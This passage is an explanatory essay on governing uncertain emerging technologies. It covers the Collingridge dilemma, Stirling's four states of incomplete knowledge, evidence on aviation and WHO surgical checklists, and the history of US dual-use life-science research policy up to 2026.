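# Checklists and foresight tools for governing uncertain emerging technologies

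## Governing a technology before its effects are known

An emerging technology is one that is new, still in development, and likely to change a large part of social or economic life. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, gives synthetic biology and service robots as examples and contrasts them with "entrenched" technologies such as antibiotics and cars, whose products and effects are familiar. Governments, companies and professional bodies often have to make rules for an emerging technology while its products and effects are still mostly expected rather than observed, and they use two kinds of tools to do so. A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone must do, confirm or answer before work may continue. A foresight tool is a structured method for exploring several possible futures to make better decisions now. AI developers and the governments that regulate them use both,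 but most experience with these tools comes from older fields, especially the life sciences.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge stated the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and the people who depend on it will defend it.

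Collingridge drew on the history of the motor car, among others. In Edwardian Britain, a Royal Commission was instructed to report on matters including the existing Motor Car Acts, foreign law and the damage cars allegedly did to roads (The Gazette). People complained about dust, which an Automobile Club officer called the chief cause of feeling against the car in notes published in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*. The responsible minister, John Burns, told Parliament that local bodies were still sending him resolutions about dust and that he was forwarding them to the commission (Hansard, 1906). The commissioners reported that July. According to The Spectator (1906), they wanted to abolish the general speed limit of twenty miles an hour, set a limit of twelve in towns and at dangerous corners, and spend motor tax revenue on better roads.

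Those were sensible answers to the harms that people could see. A century later, ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from Australia's learned academies, listed consequences including congestion, sedentary lives and the land taken up by vehicle infrastructure. British planners could foresee much of this by the early 1960s, but by then restricting cars was politically harder. *Traffic in Towns*, a report of that time, counted 6.6 million cars among 16.4 million families, forecast more than four times as many cars by 2010, and noted that before very long most electors would own one. Restrictions that would have annoyed a small minority in 1906 would have antagonised half the electorate sixty years later.

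The dilemma does not fit leaded petrol, because its danger was recognised early. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a public health menace as infectious disease. Industry ignored the early warnings, and according to the abstract in Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before scientific, court or regulatory challenges had any influence. Better knowledge in 1925 would probably not have helped much, since the existing knowledge had so little effect.

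Control has also sometimes worked better than Collingridge's argument suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest statements imply. One reason is that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose chemistry is familiar. Another is that some dangerous systems, such as civil aviation, have competent operators and layers of backup, so precaution becomes routine. The article lists three kinds of hard cases: newly discovered mechanisms of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to the technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. AI plausibly fits at least the last two.

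Collingridge offered a way to act despite his dilemma, although people who cite only the dilemma can leave the impression that he thought control was hopeless. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted decision-makers to ask what it would cost to correct a mistake, which he called the "control cost", and to prefer options with low fixed costs when they could not tell. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. A regulator can look for all of these from the start, without predicting the harms. His account is weaker on politics because he did not say how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain influence over it.

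### Four states of incomplete knowledge

A technology's effects can be unknown in several quite different ways. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguished four of them in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. He classified them by how well we know the probabilities and how well we know the possible outcomes, including whether people agree on what would count as a benefit or a harm.

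| | People agree on the outcomes | People disagree about the outcomes, or have not thought of them |
|---|---|---|
| **People know the probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **People do not know the probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Suppose a company engineers a soil bacterium that feeds nitrogen to wheat, so that farmers can buy less fertiliser.

- **Risk.** In large trials, three in every thousand workers who handle the bacterium get a rash. Everyone counts a rash as a harm, and an insurer could price it. Stirling accepts that probabilistic methods suit cases like this; his own examples include consumer products in normal use and airline safety statistics.
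- **Uncertainty.** The bacterium might wash into rivers and feed algae that kill fish. Nobody wants dead fish. But nobody has used the bacterium beside a river at full scale either, and the experts' estimates run from one in ten to one in a hundred thousand.
- **Ambiguity.** The trials show that the bacterium spreads to the next field nine times in ten. One neighbour has gained free fertiliser. Another, an organic grower, has lost the right to sell wheat as organic. Is the spread a harm? A regulator who asks "is this safe?" may reach a different answer from one who asks "is this worse than the fertiliser we use now?", and more trials would only make the nine in ten more precise.
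- **Ignorance.** This cell holds the effect that is on nobody's list, so there can be no example for the bacterium until after the event. Stirling's real example is the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, which seemed inert and benign and turned out to damage the ozone layer. Early on, formal assessments did not list that as a possible risk, and the warnings came from dissenters.

The grid sorts questions about a technology rather than technologies themselves, so one product occupies all four cells at once. Questions can also move between cells. For example, a few seasons of careful trials beside rivers would shift the question about the algae from uncertainty towards risk.

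Officials run into trouble when they treat everything as risk. Stirling gives the example of nuclear power in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*. Regulators had calculated from models that the chance of a large radioactive release was below one in a million per reactor per year. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the actual rate was worse than one in 4,000, or about one such accident every ten years across the world's roughly 400 reactors.

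*Social Control of Technological Risks* looks at the same accidents and calls civilian nuclear power a success of risk management. It compares nuclear deaths (projected radiation deaths at Fukushima that round to zero, about fifty deaths from the evacuation, and about 4,000 projected early deaths from Chernobyl) with an estimated 13,200 deaths in a single year from coal-fired power in the United States. The two accounts largely agree on what happened, but Stirling counts releases and the article counts deaths. A better reactor model would not settle which of these a government should care about, so the case involves a good deal of ambiguity as well as disagreement over probabilities.

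Stirling's *Nature* article describes the same problem in energy policy. It compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies give a very narrow range of error or none, but their results differ by orders of magnitude, so someone could use them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

Some theorists reject the grid because they see no use in separating risk from uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight drew that distinction in 1921, keeping the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, report the Bayesian view that subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something, is the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Dominic Roser argues similarly, in work summarised in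 the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, that policy-makers almost always have some probabilities and should use the best available, even if they are poor. Stirling and colleagues reply that where neither past evidence nor models can support a likelihood, a single set of probabilities is a pretence of knowledge.

The Bayesian argument is reasonable for the left-hand column. A minister who licenses the bacterium is in effect judging that the algae are unlikely, and it may be better to record that judgement as a probability. The argument is much weaker for the right-hand column, because an official can put the chance of spread at 0.9 and still not know whether to count it as a harm or a benefit. A Bayesian would ask for a scale of values to settle this, but the neighbours hold two different ones. Stirling and colleagues conclude that under ambiguity there may be no uniquely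 best answer, which is why Stirling wants expert advisers to set out the rival interpretations.

Here "ambiguity" means, roughly as it does for Stirling, that the evidence allows more than one reading or that informed people disagree about what counts as harm. Decision theorists use the word differently, which causes confusion. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on decision-making, describes their usage, in which a choice is risky if the objective probability of an outcome is known and ambiguous if it is not. Drawing from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls is risky, while drawing from an urn with an unknown mix is ambiguous. Stirling would call the second draw uncertain.

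The broader term "deep uncertainty" describes a state in which people neither know nor agree on the probabilities or the full range of outcomes. It covers the whole bottom right of the grid and part of the cells on either side. Stirling and colleagues say it accompanies many new technologies, and *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) makes a similar case about public policy on AI.

### One question, four kinds of answer

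A forecast is a statement of what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which people use to test plans rather than to predict. The difference is easiest to see in a specific decision, such as whether the agriculture ministry should let farmers use the bacterium outside trial plots from next spring.

An official with a checklist would ask the company fixed questions, such as whether anyone has measured how long the bacterium survives in river water, whether a treatment kills it in soil, and whether all the neighbours have been notified. If any answer is no, the official refuses the permit. This method is quick, and two officials should reach the same result. But the checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and the organic grower can receive the notice and still lose the price premium on the harvest.

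A forecaster might give a 70% chance that inspectors will find the bacterium outside licensed fields within three years. After three years anyone can check whether they did, and many such forecasts give the forecaster a track record. The ministry cannot decide whether to grant the licence from the probability alone, because it must also judge how much such an escape would matter.

A scenario for the same decision could be set in 2041, when fertiliser has tripled in price, four-fifths of the country's wheat depends on the bacterium, and only one company sells it. Fish begin to die downstream, and officials must work out whether the ministry can withdraw the licence. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, or come true, to be useful. If the draft licence has no withdrawal clause, or no other supplier could fill the gap, officials learn that now, while a clause is still easy to add.

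A foresight tool is a method for developing and using such stories. The ministry might bring together farmers, ecologists, fertiliser makers and organic certifiers, have them work out three or four futures, and test the draft licence against each. The exercise would probably lead to a conditional answer, such as a five-year licence for two dry counties, with public money to keep an alternative in production.

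Researchers in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* (Heo and Seo, 2021) describes foresight as influencing policy through "forecasts and estimations". Brey, however, reports that foresight analysts usually no longer claim to predict the future, only to describe plausible or possible futures, because their projections have often been completely wrong. He adds that their projections tend to be more accurate over one to five years than over thirty.

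### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance aims to make this kind of exploration a regular part of how institutions steer technology, early enough to influence its development. The best-known version, from the political scientist David Guston, combines foresight, public engagement, and "integration", in which social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers while the research can still change direction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built a similar framework. Its *Emerging technology governance* (2023) starts from the Collingridge dilemma and calls for anticipation, early inclusion of people whom innovation usually leaves out, and the ability to change course, partly through standards and codes of practice that are easier to revise than statutes. It treats predicting a technology's path as very difficult or even impossible, but exploring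 the possibilities as still necessary. According to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, which also describes a toolkit for applying the framework to neurotechnology, ministers welcomed a version of it in 2024. Such systems can be hard to sustain. Heo and Seo compared four countries, relying partly on their own judgement, and found that foresight had been losing importance in Britain and the Netherlands since 2012. It had lasted in Finland, where the prime minister's office issues a report on the future in every electoral period and a standing committee of parliament reviews it.

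## How a checklist works and what it achieved in aviation and surgery

Pilots and surgeons have used checklists long enough for researchers to observe the checklists in use and measure the results. Both professions use them for tasks they repeat every day and understand well, so these results give a fair idea of the best a checklist can do.

### The parts of a checklist

A checklist needs a fixed moment at which other work stops. Airlines split the checks for a flight into short lists, one for each stage, such as engine start, taxi, take-off and landing. The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist is divided in the same way. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists its 19 items under three pauses.

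| Pause | Who takes part | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | At least the nurse and an anaesthesia professional | The patient has confirmed name, operation and consent; the blood-oxygen monitor works; everyone knows about any allergy |
| Before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone has given their name and role; the surgeon describes the critical steps; the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour or does not need them |
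| Before the patient leaves the room | The nurse reads aloud; surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist discuss recovery | The needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete; the specimen carries the right patient's name |

The items matter as much as the timing. Pilots call an item a "killer item" if leaving it out can cause an accident by itself. An example is extending the flaps, the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed. Degani and Wiener (1993), in *Cockpit Checklists*, describe a long-running argument about whether to list other items, such as the pilot's shoulder harness. An engineer would want to check every setting. The argument against listing the harness is that pilots fasten it out of habit, forgetting it is very unlikely to cause a crash, and every extra item makes them more tempted to rush or skip the list.

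Pilots run a checklist in two main ways. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out an item, someone carries it out, and they go on to the next. With "challenge-response", which most airlines used when Degani and Wiener wrote, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One of them then reads out each item, and the other checks the switch or dial and answers. This gives the crew two safeguards, because they can use the list to find steps they forgot, and each pilot can catch the other's mistakes. A do-list lacks the first safeguard, so if a radio call interrupts the crew and they resume one line too low, they may never notice the skipped item.

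A checklist can aid memory, force a conversation and create a record. US aviation rules require a cockpit check that does not depend on the crew remembering the items. When a surgical team exchange names and the surgeon describes the difficult part of the operation, a nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to speak up later, even though the exchange has not reminded anyone of a forgotten step. A checklist can also leave a record that someone is accountable for, so that managers and regulators can see whether people did the checks. But people can tick boxes without looking at anything, so a checklist can produce a perfect record without aiding memory or starting a conversation.

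### What Degani and Wiener saw in the cockpit

Within 25 months in the late 1980s, three American airliners had accidents for which investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. In two of them, at Detroit and Dallas-Fort Worth, the crews tried to take off without extending the flaps. At a hearing on the Detroit crash, Earl Wiener, who studied how people work with machines, testified that he knew of no research in his field on how to design a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then studied the subject for NASA and first published their work as *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990).

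Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews from one airline, over 72 flights and about 140 hours. The crews did not know what the researchers were looking for. Degani and Wiener also interviewed fifteen pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents.

Observers saw crews take many shortcuts. At night, some pilots took out the checklist card but left the light off, so they must have been reciting it from memory. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot. Some pilots read out the items without looking up to check their colleague's work, and the colleague often gave the right answer without checking the switch. Some crews called out several items in one breath and got a string of answers back. When a list was long, crews tended to use it as a do-list to save time.

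In the cockpit recording from the Dallas crash, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer gave the correct reply, including the setting and the indicator light, less than a second later, but the flaps were not out. Even looking at the flap handle might not have revealed the error, because many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed had at some time looked at a wrong setting and seen the right one.

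Interruptions caused other failures. Pilots often relied on landmarks or events to remind them to start a list. Other pilots at the airline involved in the Detroit crash testified that they usually finished the taxi list within a minute or two of starting to taxi. The crew that crashed had to deal with new weather information and check runway data first, and by the time they finished, the aircraft had passed the places that normally served as a reminder.

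Managers and regulators could make matters worse by using the checklist as a "dumping site", in Degani and Wiener's phrase. At one airline, the "no smoking" sign came on automatically when the wheels went down, as a signal for the cabin crew to prepare for landing. After two landings with flight attendants still standing in the aisle, a government inspector made the pilots switch the sign on by hand and added this step to the landing checklist. This gave the pilots an extra task at a busy moment, which the automatic sign had spared them.

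Degani and Wiener drew up eleven guidelines, including these:

- **Answer with the value.** A pilot can say "checked" without looking, but has to read the dial to say "altimeter 30.10".
- **Split long lists.** Some older airliners had as many as 76 items to check before engine start.
- **Put the killer items first.** The chance of an interruption grows with every minute.
- **Finish critical lists well before take-off.** The crew then have time to find a mistake and correct it.
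- **Repeat the few critical settings that may change.** A new runway, for instance, can require a different flap setting.
- **End by announcing that the list is complete.** Everyone can then turn to the next task.

Some of these rules conflict. Repeating an item makes the list longer, and putting killer items first can break up an order that follows the layout of the cockpit. Degani and Wiener would usually give priority to the killer items, but they did not test the guidelines against one another. Their work is very good on how checklists fail, but they did not set out to produce statistics, and it does not show how many crashes checklists prevent.

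### Two large studies of surgery

Haynes and colleagues tested the WHO surgical checklist in 2007 and 2008 in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. Deaths in hospital within thirty days of the operation fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. One plausible reason is that the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%.

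Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the outcomes of more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

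Ontario had enough patients to rule out a fall in deaths of nearly half, as seen in the eight hospitals. The range of uncertainty around its result runs from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, so a modest benefit is possible.

### Poor use, weak studies or better hospitals

Ontario's surgical teams may not really have been using the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, a figure that The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* questions. Counts elsewhere have been much lower. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital whose staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. A 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations.

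At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters for patients whose teams completed the whole list, but did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this gap comes from differences between the patients, which would make it weaker evidence for the poor-use explanation than it appears. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death is more likely to skip the form and also more likely to lose the patient.

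Training is another possible difference. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Several of the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive training. But training doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) includes a British study in which staff had a one-day teamwork course and follow-up coaching. Their patients' complication rate rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while the rate in a comparison group fell slightly.

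The other doubt is about the 2009 study, which had no comparison group. The checklist was also not the only thing that changed. Before introducing it, the researchers told the local leader at each hospital where that hospital's care was deficient. The teams also knew they were being studied, and people who know this often work more carefully (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but this does not rule out the effect, because teams without an observer knew about the study too.

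The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, such as counting the sponges. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff already completed all six for 94% of patients. That figure did not change after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have caused the drop, or it may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order. The trial compared departments that had started using the checklist with those still waiting, which made it less likely that a general improvement over time would be mistaken for an effect of the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell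 from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance.

The 11.5% covers only operations in which the team used all three parts of the list, about 73% of the total. Including the rest reduces the improvement only slightly, from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. A bigger worry is that orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases before the list and 55% after it. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large effect, but the trial randomised only five departments.

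Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2017) later examined how the list might have worked at one of the two hospitals in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and more patients had warming blankets. Antibiotics can hardly explain the whole fall in infections, because nearly half of the additional patients who received them in time would otherwise have had to develop one.

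Hospitals also differed in how much they could gain from a checklist, which can add little where staff already do nearly everything on it. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in rich countries, where the change was not statistically significant. De Jager and colleagues found the same pattern across 25 studies. Three-quarters of the studies in developing countries that measured deaths showed a significant fall, while none of those in developed countries did. In one of the developing-country studies, a randomised trial of 700 patients in India, deaths fell from 10% to 5.7%.

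Ontario's numbers were also small partly because about 61% of its procedures were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist was introduced and 1.58% afterward. That rate started slightly higher than the rate in the 2009 study but did not fall by a comparable amount.

Later evidence from Scotland complicates the division between rich and poor countries. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of about 5.5 million hospital patients. Deaths among surgical patients were 36.6% lower after hospitals introduced the checklist, and they fell fastest while it was being introduced. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part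 of a national safety programme, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checklist itself.

The surgical checklist probably prevents complications where teams use it properly, and it helps most where they had been skipping basic steps. Its effect on deaths in well-run hospitals is less certain. Ontario's experience suggests that a government achieves little by ordering hospitals to use a checklist and publishing how often they report using it.

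*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, found few descriptions of how surgical teams actually complete the checklist. More recent work concentrates on how hospitals organise its use. Habtie, Feleke and colleagues, in *Beyond compliance* (2025), recommend building the checklist into routine work and monitoring its use continuously. Researchers in Croatia had identified rank within the surgical team and persistent logistical problems as key barriers, so they held structured discussions with team leaders and hospital managers (*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, 2025).

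### What the successes had in common

The successful checklists covered tasks that people repeat. Surgeons perform more than 200 million operations a year, and an airline crew may run the same lists several times a day. Repetition lets people practise and lets designers test a list and remove lines that don't help. The Harvard School of Public Health's announcement of the 2009 results, *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, stressed that checklists must be short, simple and carefully tested in the real world.

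The designers also knew what usually went wrong. Surgeons had seen wounds become infected because antibiotics were given late, and airlines had lost aircraft because crews had not set the flaps. Both failures have a known remedy that takes a minute or two. A normal checklist helps little in an emergency that its designers never imagined.

Feedback came quickly. Haynes and colleagues followed patients for at most thirty days, and hospitals could see their weak points before they began. Peter Pronovost's work on catheter infections was another well-known success. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per thousand days of catheter use within eighteen months. With monthly counts like these, a hospital would soon notice if its checklist had stopped working.

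Finally, the people who used the list had helped to shape it. The eight hospitals adjusted the WHO list to their own routines, and the Norwegian researchers adapted it before their trial. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) cites a review which found that surgical teams used checklists more, and with better results, when they had helped design them. The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the others. In Ontario the type of list made little difference, but only nine hospitals there are known to have written their own, too few to settle the question.

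An emerging technology lacks most of this. Checklists suit the procedures that laboratory staff repeat when working with the engineered soil bacterium, such as sterilising equipment, but the first release across a whole farming region happens only once. Nobody has a record of past failures from which to choose the killer items, and damage to a river might take years to appear. The ministry deciding whether to license the bacterium can at least ask farmers, ecologists and its own inspectors to help write the list, although that would not settle the neighbours' dispute over the bacterium's spread.

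Structural engineering may be a closer model for emerging technologies than surgery. Madaio and colleagues explain that engineers use checklists to make sure that the people involved in a project have met and discussed its risks, many of which they may not know in advance. These checklists serve more to start a conversation than to aid memory. It is hard to say whether they make buildings safer, because projects take so long and differ so much that researchers have mostly had to study the checklists in simulations.

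## Lists of dangerous experiments in the life sciences

Biologists and officials in the United States have spent more than twenty years writing checklists for dual-use research, meaning work with a legitimate purpose, such as developing a better vaccine, whose results someone could also use to do harm. Such harm has left almost no record to learn from. They therefore had to work out by reasoning which experiments might one day help to cause an epidemic, whereas the designers of the surgical checklist could count infections.

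### The seven experiments of 2004

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, wrote the first influential list in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). People usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee singled out seven "experiments of concern", which the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* uses to teach the subject. They are experiments that would:

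- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- help a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

Under the committee's plan, scientists would need approval from a local biosafety committee before doing any of these experiments. About 400 American institutions already had such a committee to oversee genetic engineering. A new national body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), would advise on the whole system. The committee preferred to build what the National Research Council called "communication channels" between scientists and government, so that each side would know of potential problems, rather than ban any field. The structural engineers' checklists serve a similar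 purpose, since they exist mainly to prompt discussion.

The government set up the board, but for eight years it did not require anyone to ask the seven questions.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams reported altered viruses that could spread between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

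Two of the seven items, easier spread and a change of host, described this work well. But nobody had to consult the list when NIH awarded the grants. Local committees checked that the laboratories could contain the virus, and the NSABB considered misuse only after the teams had written up their results. By then the board could only advise on what the journals should print. The Fink committee had chosen the right items, but the government had not required work to stop at any point for a check against them.

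In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Influenza researchers then agreed to a voluntary pause, which lasted about a year. The Dutch government, using a list written for a different purpose, told Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. In March 2012, after looking at revised manuscripts and hearing more from the researchers, the board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by twelve votes to six.

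That vote gives some idea of how consistently experts apply such criteria. Eighteen people had read the same paper and heard the same briefings, and a third of them disagreed with the rest about whether the benefits of publishing it outweighed the risks. The work clearly matched an item on the list, so that was not in dispute. We cannot infer from one vote on an exceptional paper how often reviewers would disagree about ordinary grant applications, where even the match to the list may be in doubt.

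### Two lists joined together

The White House issued its first binding policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It combined a list of fifteen dangerous microbes and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, with a list of seven kinds of experiment. The second list resembled the Fink committee's, but it dropped the item on weapons, combined drug resistance and escape from detection into one item, and added items on making a population more susceptible to an agent and on bringing back extinct agents. A companion policy in 2014 explained what universities had to do.

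Under these rules, a scientist who worked with any of the fifteen agents had to report it to a university committee. The committee asked whether the work was likely to have any of the seven effects and, if so, whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm. Checking for a listed agent took a moment and assessing the effects took some expertise, but only the question about misuse called for a broad judgement about society. If the committee answered yes to both questions, the university had thirty days to notify the funder and ninety days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. The research could usually continue under that plan.

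Most laboratories could stop at the first question, so the policy was easy to follow. It was also narrow, since the fifteen agents did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2014 the government separately paused funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The term covers experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, though in this debate it usually means dangerous ones. As Reason (2025) recounts, a new framework in 2017 let the funding resume, provided that a panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. Critics have long argued that none of these policies stopped the most dangerous work.

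### The horsepox synthesis

In 2017 the public learned that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had recreated horsepox, a virus that many believed extinct, from synthetic DNA. An American company had funded the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Biosecurity experts mainly feared that the work made it easier to bring back smallpox, a related virus that health workers eradicated in the 1970s. Some added that safer smallpox vaccines already existed.

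The 2012 US policy included the revival of extinct agents among its seven experiments, but only if the agent was also one of the fifteen on its list. The list included smallpox but not horsepox, so a committee following the policy literally would have answered no to the first question and stopped there. The policy did not apply to the horsepox work anyway, because it was done in Canada and funded by a private company. The National Research Council had warned in 2004 that regulating only American researchers would have little effect, because the knowledge and tools had already spread widely.

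The speed of science does not fully explain this gap. According to *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research*, the Fink committee discussed three recent experiments in some detail, including the synthesis of poliovirus, published in 2002. The committee therefore knew that scientists could build a virus from scratch, yet none of its seven items covered doing so. The 2012 drafters came closer, but they limited their item on extinct agents to a list of familiar threats.

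No funder had asked the question, so the journals had to, as they had with the influenza papers. *PLOS ONE* published the horsepox paper in January 2018 after its dual-use committee approved it.

### A wider policy that hardly took effect

In May 2024 the Biden administration expanded both lists. The list of fifteen agents grew to include everything on the main federal register of dangerous microbes and toxins, along with other pathogens that need high containment. The list of experiments grew from seven to nine. A second category, for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, replaced the 2017 framework.

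NIH (2025) planned to apply the new rules from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the rules. NIH withdrew its plan two days later and, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*, stopped taking new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

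The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months, and meanwhile officials had to decide which existing projects to stop. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. That share is surprising for a list of potential catastrophes, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the paused work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

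### How the review works in late 2026

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It abolishes only one of the two lists, although it describes itself as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The policy now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm living things, but it keeps a list of seven outcomes that are nearly the same as the seven experiments of 2012.

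The bigger change is that the government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research at all. Research falls into this category if it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". "Potential" dangerous research, which might produce one of the outcomes, can receive money after a review.

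Suppose a laboratory wants to study how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a new drug. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes, so the application would go through these steps:

1. Before applying, the lead scientist decides whether the project meets either definition and confirms the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies the application under penalty of law.
2. If the project may meet a definition, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
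3. The funding agency checks the scientist's answer, including a "no", and can flag a project that the university missed. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the forbidden category.
4. A single national board of scientists, security officials, ethicists and others makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.
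5. Once the work has begun, the university committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Scientists must now ask the seven questions before a project is funded, which did not happen in the influenza case. They must also keep asking them during the work, so an unexpected result can stop a project that everyone had cleared. If such a result is not recognised and reported, the university can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years.

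The rules would now cover some experiments like the horsepox one, but not all. An American team seeking federal money to revive an extinct virus would have to declare the work, whether or not the virus was on a list of known threats. A foreign laboratory with private funding could still go ahead. The drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation.

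Much of this has not yet been put into practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency has issued its own guidance and the national board exists. The guidance was due by 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running record of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed it under future developments.

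### The dispute over lists

A list of named agents has practical advantages. A laboratory manager can check it against the contents of a freezer, and two universities using it should agree on which projects need special review. A young researcher can tell before choosing a topic whether it will need that review, and a committee can spend its time on the few projects that match.

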